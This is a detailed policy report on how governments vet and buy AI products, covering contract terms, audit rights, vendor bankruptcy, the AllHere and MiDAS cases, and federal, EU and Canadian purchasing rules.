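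The Open Contracting Partnership, a nonprofit that works on public purchasing, spoke to more than 50 practitioners and experts in the United States, Europe and elsewhere. It reports in *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* (2025) that agencies mostly buy ready-made tools, that central offices increasingly negotiate for whole governments, and that a lot of AI arrives through free pilots, grants, university partnerships or updates to existing software. "AI adoption and AI procurement are diverging," Kaye Sklar, one of the researchers, said in StateScoop's *How to buy AI for government*. The nonprofit doesn't say how many interviewees described each trend, so its work is better evidence that these routes exist in many places than of how common they are.

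Central buying could improve due diligence, because one competent team can question a vendor on behalf of fifty agencies. But that team can't know how each agency will use the product. A writing assistant that is harmless for drafting newsletters could do damage if caseworkers use it to summarise evidence of child abuse. The central team can check the vendor and much of the product, but each agency still has to check whether the product is suitable for its own work.

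Interviewees also described problems caused by too much checking. The Open Contracting Partnership heard that cautious approval processes often slow down even low-risk projects, and a military official told Autio and colleagues that "the risk of inaction is greater than the risk of action". Some of the seven cities responded by sorting requests first, giving low-risk tools a quick look and reserving their few experts for systems that could affect people's rights or safety. A reviewer in one city said that staff with a low-risk request would "be on your way tomorrow". This sorting can go wrong because someone has to judge the risk before anyone has examined the product, often from the vendor's description.

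### Surveys of school districts and a federal review

Surveys can give some idea of how common a practice is, which interviews can't. *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), a survey by CoSN, an association of school technology leaders, received 607 responses from US school systems between 14 January and 1 March 2026. Most districts now vet free software before schools use it, but only 29 percent require information on whether a product is accessible to all learners, according to EdSurge's *School IT Officials Worried About AI Adoption, Cybersecurity* (2026). The share of districts with AI guidelines rose from 57 percent in 2025 to 79 percent in 2026, according to Sogolytics, the research company that helped run the survey.

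CoSN's *Key Findings Highlight Expanding Role of EdTech Leaders* reports a similar trend from an earlier round, with 59 percent of districts keeping a list of approved apps in 2025, up from 42 percent in 2023. According to Government Technology, when CoSN asked its members about using AI in school operations, only 12 percent reported "clear direction on oversight" and about 22 percent said their leaders weren't focused on the subject.

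These percentages measure whether procedures exist, not whether anyone tests the products. A guideline may cover when students can use a chatbot but not how to choose one. An approved app may have passed a privacy check years before its maker added AI. EdSurge notes that schools often rely on vendors' own data and lack the means to review the software themselves. Education Week reported in August 2026 that the US Department of Education had given districts little guidance on buying AI. The results also come from technology leaders describing their own departments, and those with a process may have been more willing to reply.

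The most detailed recent evidence on federal agencies comes from documents and interviews. FedScoop reports that GAO analysed 44 AI contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. GAO's April 2026 report reviewed 13 AI acquisitions, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. Officials described a shortage of technical experts and said that AI costs were hard to understand. Agencies also failed to collect lessons, so a team that wrote a good test or contract term had no reliable way to pass it on. This matters more as purchases increase, and GAO found that federal agencies' reported use of AI more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. The counts of 44 and 13 are sample sizes and don't show what share of federal purchases anyone tested.

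### Whether better vetting prevents failures

The forms, interviews and contract reviews indicate that buyers often lack usable evidence of how well a product performs, and that many couldn't judge the evidence if they had it. The agreement between the FactSheet study and the seven-city study counts for less because three researchers worked on both and each recruited partly through existing contacts. But the Governance Lab, the Open Contracting Partnership and GAO reached similar conclusions about expertise with different people, and the forms are written evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

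The sources agree less about free software. Most school districts report vetting it, while several city officials said it had escaped their review. Schools may be stricter because they handle children's data, or the surveys may describe the official process while the interviews describe what happens in practice. Both accounts could be true, since San Diego shows that a district can have a process for approving purchases and still not know which of its products contain AI.

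None of these studies follows a set of purchases from the first check to the eventual result, so none shows that better vetting is linked to fewer failures. People's own accounts can't establish that link, partly because officials have reasons not to publicize failures. Colorado's chief information officer told StateScoop that his plan to run dozens of pilots and keep only the best 5 percent had raised eyebrows, because taxpayers don't want to hear about "failed" projects.

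A simple comparison of careful and careless buyers could also make good vetting appear to cause failures. Agencies are likely to vet the riskiest products hardest, and those products may fail more often even after extra checks. Careful agencies are also more likely to notice and record failures.

Choosing at random which products to test would avoid most of these problems. The GovAI Coalition could ask its members to list products they plan to buy without an accuracy test, then give a short test to a random half. A year later, reviewers who did not know which products had been tested would look for serious failures in both groups. If 20 percent of untested planned purchases ended in a serious failure and testing halved that rate, the trial would need about 200 planned purchases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It should count every planned purchase,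 including those the agency dropped after a bad test, because avoiding bad purchases is one of the main ways a test can help. It should also record the staff time spent and any useful products that agencies rejected because of the tests.

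## Contract terms and audit rights

A buyer that could not find out enough before signing can still protect itself in the contract by withholding payment until the product works, reserving the right to inspect it, and including a way to end the contract. Most of these powers depend on the vendor having money, staff or future business to lose, so a clause that works well against Deloitte may be worthless against a startup that has just furloughed its employees.

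### Payment, warranties and acceptance tests

Under a contract with acceptance milestones, the agency pays for each piece of work only after confirming that it meets a written requirement. Withholding payment is the agency's best protection, because it doesn't have to sue to recover money it hasn't paid. Louisville instead paid AlphaRoute in full before any child had ridden the new bus routes.

Badly chosen milestones remove that protection. If the vendor earns a third of the price for a design document, the agency pays that third before it sees any working software. In a handout, the Open Contracting Partnership (2026) advises states to pay for measurable outcomes instead of deliverables, and gives a 40 percent cut in documentation time as an example. But a tool can save time by producing inaccurate notes, so payment should also depend on accuracy. If the agency holds back large payments,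 a startup may run out of money while it waits. Frequent small milestones reduce that risk.

A performance warranty is a promise that a product will meet a stated standard, but the standard is often too loose to enforce. WMATA, the Washington, D.C., transit authority, uses an *Artificial Intelligence Terms Annex* in which the contractor promises to do the testing needed to ensure that AI outputs are "materially predictive, reliable, explainable" and safe. Lawyers could dispute whether a chatbot that gets one answer in ten wrong is materially reliable. A usable warranty names the measure, the test cases, the person who scores them, the pass mark and the remedy. The measure also has to count the relevant errors. ShotSpotter's contract in New York had a 90 percent target, but false alerts could not lower the score.

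The pass mark needs to allow for chance. Suppose a vendor warrants 95 percent accuracy and the agency tests 300 cases. If the contract treats more than 15 errors as a breach, a tool that is exactly 95 percent accurate will fail 43 percent of the time by chance. If a breach instead requires at least 22 errors, that tool will fail only about 5 percent of the time, while a tool that is really 90 percent accurate will still fail about 95 percent of the time. A vendor that reasonably refuses the stricter limit has little reason to refuse this one.

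An acceptance test checks whether the product meets its warranty before the agency pays. It would have exposed Banjo's missing AI and Louisville's missing bus stops. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) suggests having the system's future users act out realistic scenarios. A contract for case-handling software might require that staff can override every recommendation and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. A caseworker could test this in minutes by overruling the software and checking the log. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper does not test it in a purchase. Chile's digital agency does something similar, checking vendors' claims in an internal "sandbox" before full deployment, according to the Open Contracting Partnership.

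Commercial contracts often treat the buyer's silence as acceptance after a set number of days, so an agency that is too busy to run its acceptance test may accept the product without realizing it.

### Audit rights

An audit right lets the buyer, or someone it appoints, inspect and test the system and its records after acceptance. It is the main contractual protection against a product that gets worse over time or a vendor that stops answering questions after the sale. How much an auditor can find depends on the access the contract grants.

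| Access to | What an auditor can find | What an auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Wrong answers in cases the agency has already handled | Where the software sent the data, and how it would treat cases that haven't come up |
| Logs | Which version ran, what data it used and when staff overruled it | Anything the vendor chose not to record |
| A test interface | Error rates on new or invented cases, and whether changing one detail changes the result | Faults in the live system, if the test copy differs from it |
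| The model, code and training data | The rule or the data that caused an error | How often the error happens, unless the auditor also runs cases |

Vendors object most to opening their code, but auditors often don't need it for software that learns from data. With the logs and a test interface, an agency can measure errors and see where its data goes. The logs would have shown whether Los Angeles's chatbot was sending student records abroad. Running invented patients through the Arkansas software would have exposed its diabetes error. Access to the code would have helped with MiDAS, because people wrote its rules, and anyone who read them could have seen that it treated a failure to respond as fraud.

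Existing clauses vary in how clearly they grant this access. The City of Everett, in Washington State, has a contract with the AI vendor Govstream that lets it "observe or audit any relevant work processes, services, or documents". This broad wording leaves room to dispute whether the city may run thousands of its own cases through the software. The state's template, the Washington State Department of Enterprise Services' *Generative AI Contract Clauses* (2025), is more specific. It provides for reasonable access to training data, the algorithm, inputs, outputs and logs, at no cost to the agency. It does not mention a test interface, and a startup that builds on another company's model cannot hand over that model's training data if it doesn't have it.

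Under the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), the public body pays its own auditor and also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its effort. The supplier loses the fee if the audit shows that it broke its obligations. If the auditor charges €40,000 and the supplier's fee is €10,000, the public body pays €50,000 for a clean audit and still pays €40,000 for one that finds a breach. A buyer could reasonably ask that a supplier at fault also repay the auditor's bill. The clauses do stop a supplier from suspending its work over a fee dispute.

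Vendors commonly object that an audit would expose trade secrets. This objection is reasonable for source code and training methods, especially when the agency's records are open to public requests, but much weaker for test results. *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) describes a vendor of translation software that called its accuracy figure proprietary, so the agency could not compare the vendor with the other bidders. A competitor cannot copy a translation system from its error rate. The contract can address both concerns by having an independent auditor inspect the code under a confidentiality agreement and by stating that test results and the auditor's conclusions are not confidential.

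A draft federal clause would let agencies test a vendor's AI for bias, truthfulness and safety at any time without disclosing their methods, according to the legal blog Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). Agencies could then suspend the system or end the contract if it failed the government's "Unbiased AI Principles". Keeping the questions secret stops vendors from preparing for them, but a vendor that never learns how the government tested its product cannot show that the test was wrong. The government could avoid this problem by releasing the questions after each test and writing new ones for the next. In August 2026 the clause was still a draft, and the Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, was objecting that its language was too broad.

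The most common weakness of audit rights is probably that agencies don't use them. Few agencies have staff who can test AI, and the AI Now Institute's *Attach Strong Conditions to Government Procurement of AI Technology* argues that outsourcing reduces the technical expertise they do have. A vendor has little reason to fear an audit clause if it knows the agency has no auditor. The Chicago and New York audits of ShotSpotter came from permanent audit offices with their own staff, not from police departments using contractual audit rights.

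An agency can make an audit more likely by specifying the date, auditor and budget in the contract. For example, if it set aside two percent of a $1 million contract, it would have $20,000, or less than $3,000 a year over seven years. That would pay for someone to rerun a prepared set of test questions every year, but not for an audit by an outside firm. Agencies that use the same product could share one audit if their contracts let them exchange the results.

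### Changes, incidents and data

Vendors often update AI products, and an update can make earlier acceptance test results unreliable. Washington State's template requires notice within 30 days of any modification to the system or its data, with a plain description of the effects. Read literally, this lets a vendor send the notice up to 30 days after the change. An agency using the software for benefits decisions should ask for notice before the change, time to rerun its test, and the option of staying on the old version if the new one fails. A startup that relies on a large company's model may be unable to promise continued access to the old version, because the large company decides when to retire its models.

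Notice clauses can also alert an agency to AI added to software it already has, as may have happened with San Diego's grading tool. The District of Columbia's *AI Procurement Handbook* requires a clause that makes contractors report any AI they have not previously disclosed, including AI from subcontractors. The contracting officer can order them to stop using it until the District approves it. The clause belongs in all solicitations for services and information technology, whatever the purchasing method, so it also covers vendors who don't think of themselves as selling AI.

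Incident clauses set a deadline for reporting problems. The draft federal clause would require contractors to report security incidents within 72 hours, send daily updates and preserve the evidence for 90 days. But a benefits system that wrongly rejects a thousand people has not had a security incident, so the contract also needs to list harmful errors as reportable. Everett's contract covers more by requiring Govstream to promptly report any "discovered system behavior" that violates the city's requirements. A vendor that never looks for errors won't discover them, so this clause works best alongside regular testing.

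Limits on data use are meant to stop a vendor from selling public records, training its models on them or moving them somewhere unsafe. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix F* (2026), a checklist for justice agencies, would have vendors certify that they will not train on an agency's data without written consent, and would let the agency audit their data practices. The exact verbs in these clauses matter. AllHere's contract restricted storing student data outside the United States, but its former engineer complained mainly about processing it abroad. Washington State's template bars contractors from storing, using or transmitting agency data abroad, which would have covered his complaint.

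### Indemnification and ways out

According to the City of Everett, its AI terms override any conflicting terms in the contract and include an indemnification clause that requires Govstream to pay for third-party claims arising from a breach of the AI terms. If a resident sued over an error caused by such a breach, Govstream could have to pay. The clause would not entitle the city to a refund for software that didn't work, because no third party would have made a claim.

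Many contracts also cap a vendor's liability, often at the fees the customer has paid. A $100,000 cap would have covered only 0.5% of Michigan's $20 million settlement over MiDAS. The National Law Review recommends higher caps for sensitive data and foreseeable harm, and excluding indemnification from the cap. Even with uncapped indemnification, a startup with $500,000 in the bank can pay at most $500,000 unless insurance covers the claim.

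Some termination clauses let the agency leave only after a breach, which the vendor may dispute, while others let it leave for any reason after giving notice. The Open Contracting Partnership's handout recommends a notice period of 60 to 90 days and a short first term, renewable based on performance, instead of a fixed 60-month term. Schools with Evolv scanners needed a federal order to get out of their contracts, and a clause letting them leave for any reason after giving notice would have spared them the wait. Such a clause would have helped Michigan less, because the state could not stop paying unemployment benefits while it replaced the software.

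An agency that leaves a vendor needs its data back in a format that another product can read. The European clauses let the public body choose a common file format and demand evidence that the supplier has destroyed its copies. Both duties require the vendor to cooperate when it has the least reason to. The agency is safer if it keeps the main copy in an account it controls and can withdraw the vendor's access.

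The agency may also need the software itself. Under a source-code deposit, or escrow, the vendor gives a copy of the code to an independent company, which releases it to the agency if the vendor stops supporting the product. Deposits go out of date unless the vendor renews them with each version, and the only way to confirm that a deposit is complete is to build a working system from it. For an AI product, the deposit should also include the trained model, the prompts, the settings and a list of outside services. If the product runs on GPT-4, which the vendor cannot deposit, the agency will need its own OpenAI account.

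### The GovAI and European texts

Few agencies have lawyers who can write all these terms from scratch, so public bodies have published model texts to copy. Agencies can attach the GovAI Coalition's vendor agreement to their own contracts as an addendum. GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) describes ten provisions, and *Government AI Coalition* (Gehami, Doty and Jacquez, 2024) gives the headings in a slightly earlier outline. The European model clauses come in a full version for "high-risk" AI, the category with the heaviest duties under EU law, and a lighter version for everything else. Only the full version has detailed audit terms, according to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*. The clauses are not binding, as Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* notes, so a buyer can change or ignore them.

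| Point | GovAI vendor agreement | EU high-risk clauses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | A performance provision, and a duty to keep an accurate AI FactSheet | Tests against thresholds set in advance, with accuracy levels that the buyer writes into a blank annex |
| Acceptance | Not a heading in the outline | The supplier tests the system, on the buyer's premises if asked, and declares when it is ready |
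| Audit | An auditing provision | One audit a year or after a substantial change, with staff interviews and site visits |
| Model changes | The vendor updates the FactSheet | A new assessment by the supplier after a substantial change |
| Incidents | An incident response provision | The supplier must have a reporting procedure and correct faults immediately |
| Data use and return | Left to a separate privacy addendum | Use only for the contract, with return or destruction on request |
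| Indemnification | Not a heading in the outline | Each side covers claims over intellectual property and data protection |
| Payment stages and source-code deposit | Not headings in the outline | None |

The GovAI agreement's best feature is that it turns the FactSheet from a voluntary form into a contractual duty. A vendor that invents an accuracy figure would then be breaking its contract, but one that just writes "high accuracy" would not, and Kuehnert and colleagues found many such vague answers. An agency using the agreement should therefore reject vague answers before it attaches the form. Everett's contract suggests how the agreement works in practice. The last headings of its AI terms closely follow the coalition's outline, and the city added indemnification.

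The European clauses are stronger on audits, since they put the supplier in default if it misses a deadline for fixing what the auditor finds. They are weaker on acceptance, because the supplier carries out the required assessment and "delivery" happens when it informs the buyer that the system meets the agreed conditions. The definition of a substantial change is weak for a similar reason. It covers only unplanned changes that affect compliance or alter the system's purpose, and in practice the supplier will usually be the first to judge whether a change does either.

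Neither text is a complete contract. The European Commission's *Draft EU Clauses* (2023) state that they contain no terms on acceptance, payment, delivery times or liability, and the 2025 version did not add a payment schedule or a liability cap. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the update "really minor" and finds its commentary of little help in fitting the clauses into a wider contract. A buyer that copies only the AI clauses could end up with a contract that describes the risks well but has no terms for withholding payment.

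Model contract clauses can also be too demanding. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands on accuracy or transparency can prolong negotiations or make them fail, and that even the strictest contract is "not a failsafe".

### What signed contracts contain

Brauneis and Goodman, in *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), sent public-records requests about predictive programs to governments across the United States, and in almost every case could not learn enough to evaluate the programs. Vendors claimed trade secrecy, but a bigger problem was that agencies had never created or obtained the relevant records. A contract that requires a test report would produce such a record.

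In 2023 the Electronic Privacy Information Center identified 621 state AI contracts. In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, Kim and Kesari (2026) found that these contracts had a median value of about $1 million and an average length of seven years. States had negotiated more than four in five of them through NASPO ValuePoint, a cooperative program in which one state settles the terms and others adopt them. A weak clause can therefore spread to dozens of governments. Local contracts can also be reused this way. In the City of Santa Ana's *Knowledge Assistant Licensing Agreement*, the vendor Madison AI agrees that other cities, counties and school districts may use the same contract.

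Kim and Kesari also classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. They counted 77 percent as boilerplate, a category that includes indemnification. Transparency terms, such as audit rights and reporting duties, made up 5.3 percent. Cybersecurity terms accounted for 3 percent, and fairness and accountability terms for 2.4 percent.

These percentages may make the contracts look worse than they are. The average contract had between 17 and 18 provisions, so a contract with one good audit clause would score about 6 percent on transparency. The 5.3 percent comes to about 200 provisions, slightly fewer than one per contract. They could be spread evenly, or a few careful agencies could have written most of them. The share of contracts with at least one usable audit right would be a better measure, but Kim and Kesari do not give it. The fairness figure is harder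 to excuse, since about 90 provisions in 215 contracts means more than half of the contracts had none.

Kim and Kesari report that Michigan's MiDAS contract had no meaningful terms on transparency, bias testing or independent performance audits, and neither did its replacement, a ten-year agreement with Deloitte worth about $78 million. They argue that with such clauses the agency could have caught the false fraud findings early. They may be right, but the agency already had the case files and appeal results, so it could have checked a sample of its own decisions without the vendor's permission.

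### When the vendor goes bankrupt

When a startup files for bankruptcy, the federal Bankruptcy Code immediately imposes an automatic stay, which halts most lawsuits, debt collection and attempts to take the company's property. An agency cannot go ahead with a suit for a refund. It will usually need the court's permission even to terminate the contract, because the contract may be valuable to the company's creditors. A clause that ends the contract automatically upon bankruptcy is generally unenforceable. An agency is in a much better position if it ended the contract over a breach before the filing.

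When the trustee in a Chapter 7 case like AllHere's sells the company's assets, lenders with collateral get the proceeds from that collateral, and the rest goes first to the costs of the bankruptcy, then to certain wages and taxes. General unsecured creditors share what remains in proportion to their claims. An agency seeking damages for a broken contract is normally one of them, because the priority governments have for some taxes doesn't cover those damages. If $100,000 were left for unsecured creditors with total claims of $5 million, an agency owed $3 million of that total would receive $60,000, or two cents on the dollar.

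If the vendor goes bankrupt, money the agency has not yet paid is worth far more to it than money it has to recover. If the agency owes $600,000 for finished work and the vendor owes it more than that in damages, the agency can usually subtract one debt from the other once the court gives permission. The agency may have to return a refund, because the bankruptcy trustee can sometimes recover payments that an insolvent company made to creditors in the 90 days before it filed.

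The bankruptcy trustee can keep a contract that both sides still have to perform, sell it to another company, or reject it. In Chapter 7, the law treats most such contracts as rejected if the trustee does nothing for 60 days. Rejection counts as a breach and leaves the agency with another unsecured claim. But section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code lets a customer with a licence to use copyrighted software or trade secrets keep using them as they stood at the time of the filing. The customer must keep paying for the licence and give up its right to subtract damages from those payments.

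Section 365(n) protection suits software that runs on the agency's own computers. It does not require the trustee to fix faults, pay for servers or provide support. Most startups sell access to software on their own servers, so the right to use it has little value if nobody keeps it running. A source-code deposit helps because section 365(n) also covers a separate agreement that entitles the customer to a copy. The contract should tie the code's release to an observable failure, such as ten days without support, because a release triggered only by bankruptcy may be hard to enforce.

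A bankruptcy trustee may try to sell personal data the vendor holds. If the vendor's privacy policy forbids the transfer, the bankruptcy code requires that the sale either comply with the policy or receive court approval after an independent ombudsman has had a chance to advise. But the code defines personal information as what individuals give a company when they obtain goods or services for personal or household use, so student records supplied by a school district may not be covered. Education privacy laws may still restrict the sale, but the district will be safer if its contract also states that the district owns the data and the vendor only holds it.

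### The AllHere contract, clause by clause

The Los Angeles school district had paid AllHere $3 million of a possible $6.2 million when the company collapsed, and the Los Angeles Times reported that the district would pay no more. The district kept the other $3.2 million because it had not paid in advance. By then it had paid about 48 percent of the maximum price and was about 48 percent of the way through the initial two-year term. The payment schedule is not public, so the match may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the district had been paying for time instead of results.

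Tying payments to accepted milestones would have reduced the loss most reliably. If the district had held back 20 percent of each payment until the chatbot had worked for six months, it would have kept another $600,000, because the chatbot ran for less than three months. An acceptance test of what the software did with student records when someone typed "Hello" could have saved more, because the district could have refused the next payment until AllHere fixed the problem. AllHere might then have run out of money sooner, but the district would have spent less and not launched the chatbot to 55,000 students.

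An audit right would have helped only if the district had used it by the spring of 2024. The district could have inspected the logs to check the engineer's claims about overseas servers. The audit terms could also have required AllHere to warn the district when it had less than six months' cash and to let its bank confirm the figures. With that warning, the district could have postponed the launch and found other people to run the system.

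Between the furlough in June and the bankruptcy filing in September, no automatic stay prevented the district from ending the contract, cutting off access to student data and collecting the latest code. Ending the contract would not have recovered money already spent, but acting before the filing would have avoided a request to the bankruptcy court. The district already owned the rights to the chatbot, so a source-code deposit would mainly have guaranteed a complete, working copy. It could not have replaced the employees who supervised the chatbot's answers. A clause allowing the district to hire AllHere's engineers if the company failed might have been more useful, and would have cost very little to include.

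The other promises would have had little value by September. A performance warranty would have given the district a claim for damages, but only as an unsecured creditor. The largest of those creditors was the saleswoman who claimed a $630,000 commission, and a district claim for the full $3 million would have been no more likely to succeed than hers. Indemnification would have been worth just as little if a family had sued over student data, unless AllHere had insurance that covered the claim.

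A performance bond could have protected the district financially. For a fee, a bonding company promises to pay the buyer up to a set amount if the vendor fails to perform, and the vendor's bankruptcy does not normally cancel that promise. The bonding company examines the vendor's accounts first because it stands to lose money if the vendor fails. AllHere might not have been able to get a bond in 2023, and a refusal would have given the district reason to examine the company's finances much more closely before signing.

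## Evaluation rules and purchasing guidance, and their cost to startups

A contract protects only the agency that negotiated it, and many agencies lack the staff to negotiate. Rules can make the same protections mandatory. Most rules written for AI purchases apply to national governments, but school districts and state agencies bought AllHere's chatbot, AlphaRoute's bus routes, Banjo's software and MiDAS.

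### What is binding, and on whom

| Rule | Who must follow it | Before award | In the contract | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US budget office memos M-25-21 and M-25-22 | Federal agencies, with exceptions for intelligence and national security | Test offered systems as far as practicable | The agency can evaluate the system regularly | Test "high-impact" uses before launch and stop any that don't comply |
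| US General Services Administration (GSA) clause, October 2026 | Contractors selling language-model products under GSA contracts | Nothing | The government may test the model and suspend it | Report harmful changes within seven days |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 for most high-risk uses | Public bodies and their suppliers | The supplier assesses the system | No standard purchasing terms | Assess effects on rights before first use, then oversee and monitor |
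| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | No test of bids | The department keeps the right to access and test the system | Publish an impact assessment before launch, then monitor results |
| State laws such as Connecticut's and Maryland's | State agencies | Follow state policies on buying AI | Depends on those policies | List the AI systems in use and assess them |

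The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued both federal memos on 3 April 2025. M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), applies to contracts that follow a solicitation issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to later renewals of older contracts. It requires agencies to test the offered systems "to the greatest extent practicable" when they evaluate proposals. Under a rule like this, Utah's evaluators would have had to try Banjo's software, or explain why they couldn't, instead of scoring the company's claims.

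The memo also requires contracts to let the agency evaluate the system regularly after the award, and vendors to provide the access and time to do it. For an independent evaluation, the agency has to choose its own data, which should resemble the data in live use and be hidden from the vendor. But OMB does not set a number of test cases or a passing score, so an agency could run ten cases, accept three errors and still comply.

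Several other useful terms are optional. OMB encourages agencies to require that new versions meet performance standards before release, and that vendors restore the old version if the new one fails. Agencies only have to consider asking for notice of new AI features.

M-25-21 adds duties for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they test such systems before launch and assess their impact. An agency that can't see the vendor's code must test another way, for example by sending the system questions and checking the answers. The agency's chief AI officer can exempt small, short pilots by certifying them, and can waive requirements for a particular system by giving written reasons.

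Some agencies have since given themselves more discretion. The Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its bans on certain uses (FedScoop, *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, 2026). In August, the government's personnel office advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category needing extra scrutiny (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026). The rules also depend on somebody being available to check the AI's work. An Agriculture Department IT official called keeping a person involved "untenable" after staff cuts (Will, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, 2026).

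### The federal contract clause

In late September 2026, GSA issued the final version of the clause that contractors were disputing in August. It did so through a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones.

Under the policy described in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the government can test a language model, as in the draft, and can now also suspend it at any time. The contractor has seven days to report a material change that weakens the model's safeguards, makes its answers materially more biased or worsens its performance, compared with 30 days in Washington State's template. A chatbot as busy as New York's MyCity, with about 1,100 questions a month, would still answer about 250 questions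 within the seven-day reporting period.

The clause also overrides conflicting terms in the vendor's standard agreements, including those users accept by clicking, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). This helps agencies that would otherwise accept whatever terms came with the software. GSA planned to add the clause in November to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-approved vendors that agencies across the government order from.

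GSA removed the list of "unbiased AI principles" that had worried contractors. Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content", a term that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said could mean very different things to different people (Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*). The Pentagon has issued its own purchasing guidance on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. If nobody has defined what counts as passing a test of ideology, a vendor can't prepare for it and an agency can't easily defend the result.

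The clause applies only when a language model is a material feature of the product. It would protect a federal agency buying a chatbot like MyCity, but not an agency buying a weapon scanner, a gunshot detector or bus-routing software. Those products account for several of the worst failures on record.

### Europe, Canada and the states

The EU AI Act's main duties for public bodies are not yet in force. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that a 2026 amendment moved the deadline for most listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists 2028 as the year the law takes full effect. The high-risk list includes systems that evaluate people's eligibility for public benefits and systems that grade students, so it would cover tools like Amsterdam's Smart Check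 and San Diego's Writable.

Once the duties apply, a public body will have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. It must also put trained people with real authority in charge of oversight, monitor how the system works and keep its logs for at least six months. The supplier has to state how accurate the system is, but the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. For most of the listed uses, the supplier assesses its own compliance, so the resulting CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity, does not show that the system was independently tested.

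Public bodies can also take on the supplier's duties by accident. Mills notes that this happens when a buyer repurposes somebody else's system for a high-risk use. A town that bought a chatbot for drafting letters and then used it to rank welfare applicants could become responsible for technical documentation it cannot write.

Canada's directive covers less of government than the EU AI Act but more kinds of software. It binds federal departments that use automated systems to make administrative decisions or help staff make them. Departments fill in a questionnaire that gives each system an impact level from I to IV, and at the upper levels a person must make the final decision. The EU Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so it might not cover a system like MiDAS. Canada's directive expressly includes rule-based systems, so a Canadian federal version of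 MiDAS would need an assessment and would probably score high enough to require a human decision before anyone lost wages or a tax refund.

In the United States, Connecticut in 2023 and Maryland in 2024 passed laws that require state agencies to list their AI systems and follow statewide policies for buying and assessing them. The lists help agencies that don't know which AI systems they have. As passed, neither law covers purchases by cities or school districts.

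### Voluntary guidance and the cases it could have changed

The guidance for local buyers is mostly voluntary. IEEE 3119-2025, a purchasing standard from an international engineering association, separates evaluation of the vendor from evaluation of the product. In Utah, scoring the two separately would have exposed the lack of evidence about Banjo's product, Live Time, however impressive the company seemed.

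The Open Contracting Partnership urges purchasing officials to involve people from across the organisation early. In Louisville, that would have put the transportation director in the planning meetings he had asked to join. Australia's digital agency told the nonprofit that the country's government agencies often bring in technical and purchasing staff too late. The digital agency has tried to get its guidance read by building it into the government's online marketplace, where officials see it while shopping.

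In 2025, the Southern Regional Education Board, a group of 16 states, published a checklist for buying school AI. *Schools Spend Billions on AI* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Leslie Eaves, who helped lead the board's AI commission, advises districts to have adults test a tool before students use it. In Los Angeles, where the chatbot allegedly tended to answer "Hello" with a student's grades, a few employees with dummy student accounts could have noticed the problem.

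Under the school proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, districts would record who validated a high-risk product and whether the tester had a financial interest in selling it. A school considering Evolv's scanner would then have had to look into the supposedly independent test report that the company had allegedly helped edit. Districts would also post an impact assessment before buying, with a two- or three-page summary for parents. San Diego's board members would have learned from such a summary that Writable used AI.

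The Federation of American Scientists overstates one of its examples when it says that AllHere, the Los Angeles vendor, misused student data. AllHere denied this, and no public finding has settled the matter. The overstatement doesn't weaken the case for naming the tester, which rests on an ordinary conflict of interest.

### Purchases that slip past the rules

M-25-22 has no minimum price, but it applies to contracts that follow a solicitation, and agencies don't issue solicitations for free trials. Price thresholds are a bigger problem in cities, because the one employee who has read the guidance may never see a cheap subscription. According to GAO, some federal agencies have also acquired AI through agreements outside the federal acquisition rules, so a clause written into those rules won't automatically apply to such agreements.

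AI inside familiar software is more easily exempted. OMB exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, and tells agencies to consider whether the product is widely sold and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. This sensibly exempts a word processor that corrects spelling. It would probably also exempt a video-meeting service, even after its maker adds a notetaker that records what residents say.

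Piggyback contracts cause a different problem, because the first government's evaluation can satisfy the rule for every later buyer. Chicago bought ShotSpotter on a contract that Louisville had put out for competitive bids. Even a careful test in Louisville would not have shown how the microphones performed among Chicago's buildings. A rule could require each new buyer to run a short local test before ordering, without repeating the competition.

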